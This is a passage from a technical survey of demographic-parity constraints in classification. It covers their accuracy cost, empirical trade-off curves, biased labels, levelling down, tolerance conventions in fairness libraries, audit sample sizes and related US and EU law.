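Exact parity may barely reduce accuracy in one problem and reduce it greatly in another. Menon and Williamson explain this difference by how closely the prediction of the label from the features agrees with the prediction of the group from the same features.

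The connection is easiest to see for a blind classifier. Accepting everyone with features x adds (P(a|x) − π_a)/(π_aπ_b) to the gap, times the share of people who have those features. Summing over all x gives

D(h) = Cov(h(x), P(a|x)) / (π_aπ_b),

where Cov is the covariance. The flat part of the curve begins at the absolute value of this quantity for the unconstrained rule. If people with η above 1/2 are no more typical of group a than everyone else is, the covariance is zero and parity costs nothing at any tolerance.

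When the tolerance is smaller than the unconstrained classifier's gap, the loss in accuracy depends on how confident that classifier was in the decisions that have to change. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The label is 1 exactly when x is above zero, and a person belongs to group a when x is above a number t. At t = 0, the label and the group coincide, so the unconstrained gap is 1 and exact parity forces an error of 0.5. At t = 0.5, they agree less often, so the unconstrained gap is 0.667 and exact parity can be reached with an error of 0.167. In both cases, the error rises linearly as the tolerance falls below the unconstrained gap, because the unconstrained classifier makes no errors and each changed decision adds one.

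In a second version of the example, η rises smoothly with x, from 0.27 to 0.73. The groups, the unconstrained rule and its gap stay the same, but at t = 0.5 exact parity now raises the error by about 0.05 instead of 0.167. The curve bends because changing a person's prediction adds the least error when their η is close to 1/2. Parity therefore raises the error most when the features strongly predict both the label and the group.

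Menon and Williamson add that a constraint has less effect when the features predict group membership poorly. Such features do lower the tolerance at which the curve becomes flat, but the curve can be very steep below that point. The blind classifier in the table loses no accuracy until the tolerance falls below 0.1. Below 0.1, the slope of its curve is −1.92, sixteen times the steepest slope for the classifier that uses group membership, and exact parity lowers its accuracy by 0.192. Its features predict group membership so poorly that it has to reject every strong applicant to remove the last 0.1 of the gap.

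### Measured curves

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues produced an early set of measured curves by limiting how far each group's acceptance rate could differ from the overall rate and varying that limit from 0.001 to 0.1. They trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest. With the worked example's group shares, a limit of 0.1 would correspond to ε = 0.17.

| Data | Examples | Label | Groups |
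|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | earns more than $50,000 | men and women |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffends | white and black defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | passes the bar exam | white and black students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | has a prestigious occupation | men and women |

Another experiment on Adult combined sex and race into four groups. The comparison methods were ordinary training, reweighing, relabelling and the threshold adjustment proposed by Hardt and co-authors.

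Errors varied much less than gaps on all the datasets. Almost every method removed much or all of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, where error rose the most in relative terms. Agarwal and colleagues' method matched or beat the others, up to statistical uncertainty. Threshold adjustment made the gap indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than their method did at an equally small gap.

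This flatness arises partly because V(0) can never exceed the share of the rarer label. Giving everyone the same label satisfies exact parity, and if that label is the more common one, the only errors are the cases with the rarer label. In the version of Adult that Boubekraoui and colleagues use, 24% of people have the label 1. An ordinary linear model has an error of about 14% there, so exact parity could add only about ten percentage points, and a classifier whose error rose by all ten would be no more accurate than one that gives everyone the label 0. On COMPAS the rarer label makes up 45.5% of cases, which leaves more room for the error to rise. A small increase in error is therefore more reassuring on COMPAS than on Adult.

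Sakata and Fukuchi's experiments from June 2026 are motivated by cases where a company needs to tighten its tolerance after deployment, for example because a regulator has changed its guidelines. Retraining a large model may be too expensive. Changing the thresholds avoids retraining, but the model's features may suit only the original rule. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, trains the features to allow for later changes, then sets the thresholds as Zeng and colleagues do.

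Hypervolume summarises each curve as the area of the accuracy–gap plane where some point on the curve is at least as good on both measures, so larger values are better. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets for the two methods that adjust thresholds.

| Data | Thresholds alone | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 (0.026) | 0.820 (0.005) | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 |
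| UTKFace | 0.820 (0.020) | 0.858 (0.025) | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 |
| Adult | 0.785 (0.041) | 0.801 (0.038) | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 (0.084) | 0.816 (0.038) | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 |

EPO and FairBiNN need a new training run for every point on the curve, while YOTO trains one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. GFB had a higher average than plain thresholds on all four datasets, but the improvement is clear only on the two photo datasets, CelebA and, to a lesser extent, UTKFace. On Adult and COMPAS, the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs. This fits the method's purpose, since a network has more freedom to reshape features from images than from a few facts about a person.

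A hypervolume does not give the error at any particular tolerance, and a few very good points can hide several bad ones. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also report an inverted hypervolume, which grows when some settings give poor results. GFB had the lowest inverted hypervolume on every dataset. On UTKFace, FairBiNN had the best ordinary hypervolume, but its inverted hypervolume was more than twice GFB's (0.258 against 0.101).

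The design of GFB also shows that "efficient" can describe either a trade-off where error falls quickly as the tolerance rises from zero or one where error is low at exact parity. The method moves people's estimated η towards the thresholds for exact parity, so a slight increase in the tolerance restores many of the unconstrained decisions at once. But these estimates are then further from 1/2, so misclassifying these people at exact parity adds more expected error. This step therefore makes error fall faster near zero tolerance without reducing it at exact parity, where any improvement has to come from better predictions.

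Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005 on seven datasets with three or more labels. An average of accuracy and fairness measures was stable on most datasets but fell on the two with the most labels when the tolerance went below 0.05. Their program also caps the multipliers at one divided by the tolerance, so lowering the tolerance changes how the algorithm runs and tightens the constraint.

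The results are clearer on their three datasets with two labels. With three fairness measures per dataset, there were nine comparisons, and in all nine no other model beat ordinary logistic regression on both prediction and fairness. The same was true of the model trained for demographic parity in six of the nine. Its gains in parity usually came with a loss of predictive quality, as the theory suggests.

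### Errors in the recorded labels

V(ε) counts errors against recorded labels. If the records are less accurate for one group than for the other, the curve can misstate the effect of the constraint and even get its direction wrong. Suppose 60% of the twelve people in group b with a recorded η of 0.4 would repay, but the lender's records wrongly list a third of these repayers as defaulters. The recorded curve stays the same, but approving all twelve would reduce the expected number of true errors while increasing the number of recorded ones.

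| Tolerance | Error against the records | Error against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0.258 | 0.234 |

Accepting the twelve people raises the error measured against the records by 0.024 but lowers the true error by 0.024. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to exact parity raises both errors, because the records for group a are correct and the two groups still differ in their true repayment rates. The bias in the records justifies a tolerance of 0.1 here, but not exact parity.

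*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that training on biased data under a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the best classifier for the true labels. Its main result is for equal opportunity. If errors in the records miss some of a group's true repayers at random, the recorded repayers are still a representative sample of them, so the true positive rate computed from the records is still correct. Biased repayment records cannot distort a demographic-parity constraint, but the constraint pushes the groups' acceptance rates together even when their true repayment rates differ, so it may overcorrect.

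In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out that earlier work is inconsistent because it cites biased labels as a reason for fairness constraints but measures accuracy against the same labels. They ran experiments in which they controlled the amount and type of bias. When they accounted for this bias in the evaluation, fairness and accuracy no longer conflicted, and in some settings they improved together.

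These results show that the measured drop in accuracy may be wrong, but a lender who has only the biased records cannot calculate the last column of the table, and so cannot tell how wrong it is. Evidence about how the labels came about has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit of past decisions or a sample of applicants whom the lender accepts regardless of their score.

Biased labels are also a poor explanation when a constraint raises accuracy on ordinary test data. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports such a rise for equalised odds on Adult and attributes it to a reduction in inherent bias. But the test labels come from the same source as the training labels and share their bias. Measured against those labels, no constrained classifier can be more accurate than the best unconstrained one. A rise in test accuracy more likely means that ordinary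 training did not find the best unconstrained classifier, perhaps because it overfitted or minimised a smooth loss that differs from the error count.

The word "cost" is also flawed because V(ε) treats a default and a refused repayer as equally bad. Suppose a default costs the lender twice as much as refusing a good customer. The best unconstrained threshold is then 2/3, which excludes the people in group a with η = 0.6. The acceptance rates become 0.3 and 0.2, a gap of 0.1, so the lender could adopt a tolerance of 0.1 without increasing its expected loss.

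### Levelling down

The curve also does not show who bears the loss. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods achieve equality by making the better-off group, or even everyone, worse off without helping the people the constraint should protect. They call this levelling down, after an older philosophical objection to equality. Derek Parfit asked in what way a change is an improvement if it harms some people and benefits nobody.

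The two sloping pieces of the worked curve differ in who gains or loses a loan. As the tolerance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, twelve people in group b gain a loan and no applicant loses one. As it falls from 0.1 to zero, six people in group a lose a loan and nobody in group b gains one. On average, 3.6 of those six would have repaid.

The blind classifier is a worse case, because the strong applicants it refuses belong to both groups. At a tolerance of 0.05, group a's acceptance rate falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and group b's from 0.5 to 0.4. This halves the gap, but group b gets fewer loans than it did before the constraint.

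Minimising error under a parity constraint produces these outcomes because refusing someone in group a counts as much as accepting someone in group b. Mittelstadt and co-authors propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead, so that developers must raise the worse-off group's rate. If each group in the example must have an acceptance rate of at least 0.5, the best attribute-aware rule accepts the twelve people in group b and refuses nobody the lender would otherwise have accepted. The only change the Lagrangian needs is one multiplier for each minimum.

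Adding a minimum rate to exact parity raises the error from 0.258 to 0.278. If group a has to keep its rate of 0.6, group b must reach 0.6 as well, so the lender has to accept four people with η = 0.1. Closing the gap this way adds 0.32 to the error per unit of gap, compared with 0.12 for refusing people in group a. The four new borrowers may not benefit, since each has a 90% chance of default.

Defenders of parity reply that the levelling-down objection does not apply when the number of places is fixed, as it is in many decisions, because parity then redistributes places between the groups. If the lender could make only 44 loans, exact parity would move about ten of them from group a to group b. In other decisions, a positive label is a burden, such as a search or a fraud investigation, so lowering the rate of positive labels in the group that faces more of them benefits that group.

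There is also a philosophical reply, associated with Larry Temkin, that equality can make an outcome better in one respect even if it is worse overall. This defends equality as a value, but it does not show that any particular loss is worth accepting. Mittelstadt and his colleagues allow that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but complain that researchers rarely report the information needed to justify it. Publishing each group's acceptance rate next to the error and the gap would help, because the same gap can result from very different changes in the two groups.

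## Choosing the tolerance: units, sample size and legal thresholds

Suppose a lender decides that the acceptance rates of groups a and b may differ by at most 0.1. Setting the tolerance to 0.1 in training software may not impose that limit, because programs measure disparity differently. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail to hold for future applicants, and some ways of enforcing it may be unlawful.

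### One number, several meanings

Agarwal and colleagues limit each group's distance from the overall acceptance rate, which is π_b|D(h)| for group a and π_a|D(h)| for group b. If c is their limit, both distances are within it exactly when

|D(h)| ≤ c / max(π_a, π_b).

With two groups of equal size, a limit of c allows a gap of 2c. With shares of 60% and 40% it allows 1.67c, and with shares of 95% and 5% only 1.05c. With three or more groups, the gap between two of them can reach 2c even if a third group is much larger than both.

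Other papers use other scales. The table lists several measures for acceptance rates of 0.6 in group a and 0.5 in group b.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups | D | 0.1 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | max(π_a, π_b) × \|D\| | 0.06 |
| Distance from the plain average of the two rates | \|D\|/2 | 0.05 |
| Covariance of acceptance and membership of group a | π_aπ_b D | 0.024 |
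| Balanced error in guessing the group | (1 − D)/2 | 0.45 |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | | 0.833 |

Even a single library can mix conventions. Fairlearn, the Python package in which Agarwal and his co-authors released their method, has a demographic-parity constraint with an argument called difference_bound, which, according to the *Mitigation* guide, limits how far each group's rate can be above or below the overall rate. But the library's tools for measuring a finished model, as used in the tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, report the largest difference between groups. A developer who trains with a bound of 0.1 on the population in the worked example may therefore see a reported difference of 0.167, although the constraint holds.

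The same mismatch affects ratios. The training constraint's ratio_bound argument compares each group with the overall rate, while Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide defines the demographic parity ratio as the lowest group rate divided by the highest. Suppose the overall rate is 0.5 and group b's rate is 0.4, which just meets a bound of 0.8. Group a's rate must then be 0.567, so the ratio between the groups is only 0.71.

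AIF360 wraps Fairlearn's implementation of exponentiated gradient and has a parameter, eps, for the allowed violation. Despite the similar name, eps may not limit the gap between groups as the ε used here does. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, compared the online documentation of five fairness toolkits and found that it varied in where, and even whether, it described basic features of each method. They found no information on whether AIF360's grid search guarantees fairness. The safest course with either library is to calculate D from the trained model's decisions.

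### Differences and ratios

If the higher acceptance rate is u, a minimum ratio of ρ allows a gap of up to (1 − ρ)u. A minimum ratio of 0.8 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.12 when the higher rate is 0.6, but only 0.012 when it is 0.06.

| Higher rate | Largest gap at a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest ratio at a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.012 | 0 |

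In the last row, a tolerance of 0.1 would let the classifier refuse everyone in the other group. Denis and colleagues equate the four-fifths rule with a tolerance of 0.2, which is correct only if the classifier accepts everyone in the group with the higher rate. They also remark that a chosen level of unfairness "has no convincing interpretation". Comparing a tolerance with the acceptance rates makes it easier to interpret.

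A ratio depends on whether the developer counts acceptances or refusals. If a bank accepts 99% of one group and 95% of the other, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96, but the ratio of refusal rates (1% and 5%) is 0.2. The difference is 0.04 either way. A ratio suits a scarce benefit such as a scholarship, where a small difference in rates can leave one group with almost nothing. When acceptances and refusals are both common, a difference is simpler and avoids this ambiguity.

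### The population's tolerance and the sample's

A program can measure the gap only in a sample. Agarwal and his co-authors therefore use two limits. The limit c applies to the population, and the program enforces a looser limit ĉ on the training data. For a group k with n_k of the n training examples, they set

ĉ = c + C′(1/√n_k + 1/√n),

where C′ depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is and on the required confidence. (The square roots apply to most common families, including linear models and neural networks.) The extra slack ensures that sampling error is unlikely to exclude the best classifier that satisfies the real constraint.

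Their Theorem 2 compares that classifier, Q\*, with the randomised classifier Q̂ that the algorithm returns. With r_k for the acceptance rate of group k and r for the overall rate, the following hold with high probability:

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q\*) + 2ν + Õ(1/√n),

|r_k(Q̂) − r(Q̂)| ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(1/√n_k) for every group k.

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The terms in ν and B are the optimisation error discussed earlier. In Theorem 3, ν shrinks like 1/√n and B grows like √n, which makes these terms as small as the sampling error. The returned classifier's error is then within a term of order 1/√n of the lowest error the constraint permits, and each group's rate is within c of the overall rate, up to a term of order 1/√n_k. The bound on the number of training rounds grows like n².

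These theorems are a poor guide to how much slack to use. With two groups and 95% confidence, C′ must be at least 3.7, before allowing for the flexibility of the classifiers. For 10,000 people in the worked proportions, the slack for group b is then 0.095. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 900,000 people.

A looser tolerance on the sample gap protects accuracy, but a lender who has promised a true gap of at most 0.1 needs a tolerance below 0.1. Suppose the gap in the sample is within 0.01 of the gap in the population for every classifier in the family. Training with a tolerance of 0.11 allows every classifier with a true gap of at most 0.1, but the program may return one with a true gap of 0.12. Training with 0.09 guarantees a true gap of at most 0.1. It also allows every classifier with a true gap of 0.08 or less, so in the worked population the tighter tolerance adds at most 0.0024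 to the error.

Without such a margin, a constrained classifier will often exceed the tolerance on new data. Training usually stops with the sample gap exactly at ε, so the true gap is roughly as likely to be above ε as below it, and a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by fitting peculiarities of the sample. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), the largest violation on the calibration data across 6,000 fits was about 0.00000000000002, but a gap could remain on test data even with a tolerance of zero, because the adjustment came from a different sample.

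### How many people a check needs

A held-out check measures the gap on people whose data played no part in training. If the sample contains n people in the population's proportions, the variance of the measured gap is

r_a(1 − r_a)/(π_a n) + r_b(1 − r_b)/(π_b n).

For rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and shares of 60% and 40%, this is

0.24/(0.6n) + 0.25/(0.4n) = 0.400/n + 0.625/n = 1.025/n.

A 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For a margin of 0.01,

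n = 1.025 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 39,400.

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is 0.063 with 1,000 people and would be 0.2 with the 100 people in the worked example. The COMPAS test set that Agarwal et al. used has about 1,980 people. With these rates and shares, its margin would be 0.045, so tolerances of 0.001 and 0.02 could not be distinguished.

Group b makes up 40% of the sample but contributes 61% of the variance. The next table, which uses the same rates and a margin of 0.01, shows that this imbalance grows quickly as the group gets smaller.

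| Share of group b | People needed | Of whom in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37,600 | 18,800 |
| 40% | 39,400 | 15,800 |
| 10% | 106,300 | 10,600 |
| 2% | 489,600 | 9,800 |

Almost all the extra people in the last row belong to group a and add little information. An auditor who can choose whom to sample should draw about equally from both groups, which brings the total back to 37,600 regardless of each group's share of the population. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore counts the minimum number of people needed from each group instead of the total.

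The demographic-parity gap does not depend on the labels, so a lender can check it on recent applicants without waiting years to learn who repaid.

Theoretical bounds for trained classifiers also depend on group size. One term in the bound of *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) is 1/(n_a + 2) + 1/(n_b + 2), which is smallest when the groups are equal. For 100 people it is 0.038 with equal groups, 0.040 with a 60/40 split and 0.153 with a 95/5 split. The 2018 bound of Agarwal and his co-authors already contained the size of each group, although the 2025 paper presents its theorem as the first to link such a bound explicitly to group imbalance.

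*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sufficient sample size that grows with (1/π_a + 1/π_b)². By this formula, the sufficient total sample is 150 times as large when the smaller group's share is 2% as when it is 40%, compared with about 12 times in the table above. The formula covers the harder case of classifiers chosen from the same data, but the square probably overstates the effect of a small group on a simple held-out check.

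The check should require a measured gap below ε. With 39,400 people and ε = 0.1, the lender can be 95% confident that the true gap is within the tolerance if the measured gap is at most 0.092. With 1,000 people, the measured gap would have to be at most 0.047. Testing many models on the same people weakens the check, because one model may pass by luck. For 20 models and 39,400 people, a simple correction lowers the limit from 0.092 to 0.086.

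### Guarantees for adjusted thresholds

Denis and his co-authors prove guarantees on the gap for classifiers that adjust thresholds after training. The guarantees are distribution-free, meaning they hold for any population, and the method can start from any probability model. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) adds differential privacy, a requirement that replacing one person's data barely changes the output. Its main result is that the gap approaches the target at a rate of log(N)/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled people used for the adjustment. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the rate of the best methods without privacy.

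Khurana and colleagues fix λ and bound how far a classifier built from estimated probabilities can fall short of the best value of the Lagrangian, which combines error and fairness. The bound is tighter when the probability estimates are accurate and few cases are close to the decision boundary. But it does not limit the demographic-parity gap itself, so a lender with a fixed tolerance still needs to check the gap on held-out data.

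Limited data also affect accuracy, because under the constraint a learner has to estimate how far to move each group's threshold as well as η. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves a lower bound on the excess error, in the least favourable population, of any method that keeps the gap within a chosen limit. It also shows that group thresholds with a small offset achieve the optimal rate. No training method can therefore remove the error that comes from limited data, though more data will reduce it.

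### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

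The rule has only ever been a rough guide to what is legal. Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. Suppose an employer selects 36 of 60 applicants from group a and 20 of 40 from group b. The ratio of selection rates is 0.83. If the employer selected one fewer applicant from group b, the ratio would drop to 0.79, below the 0.8 threshold.

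Agarwal and his co-authors describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, which is true of exact parity, but parity with a tolerance can be weaker than the rule. Rates of 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy ε = 0.1, but their ratio is only 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule also concerns employment, so for the lender in the worked example it is at most a benchmark.

Its future is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their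 likely intent. In July OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. By October the commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That is the latest reported step. The four-fifths rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until a final rule takes effect.

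Rescission would not end liability for unequal outcomes, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. However, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up cases based on disparate impact in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

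### Group membership as unequal treatment

American law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The main legal objection to parity constraints is that they reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument when it gave up its disparate-impact cases, saying that such claims effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

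The objection is strongest against separate thresholds. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)). If a classifier's score counts as such a test, the attribute-aware rule derived earlier does what this provision forbids. Many lenders also lack the data that the constraint requires, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages.

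One reply is that an attribute-blind classifier uses group membership only in training, so two applicants with the same features get the same decision, or the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But it allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity, and weighted training resembles that kind of design.

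It is uncertain how far the analogy extends, since *Ricci* concerned an exam and not a training algorithm. The analogy seems reasonable when the weights differ slightly between groups, but it is much less convincing in the earlier example with λ = 3.68, where the program gave every member of group a the label 0 and every member of group b the label 1.

Another reply relies on two older Supreme Court decisions, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on such plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse either decision. Former labour officials, including five former commissioners, made the same point in a statement reported by FindLaw, but warned that employers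 who adopt such plans now face more legal risk. A tolerance in a training script is not a plan that meets the Court's conditions, so neither decision would much help a developer who has nothing more.

Measuring the gap is easier to defend than closing it, because checking it on held-out data uses group membership without changing anyone's decision. The tutorial on fairness metrics warns that satisfying a metric does not directly imply legal compliance, and this applies to any tolerance.

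### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law restricts the use of personal data as well as the decisions made with it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a parity constraint between men and women does not need an exception to this article.

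Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process data in the listed categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

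The requirement to delete the data is easier to meet with weighted training than with separate thresholds, which can't be applied without knowing each new applicant's group. Permission to process the data does not make every use of them lawful. EU equality directives prohibit direct discrimination but let member states adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantage. The Court of Justice has interpreted that allowance narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in areas where women were under-represented.
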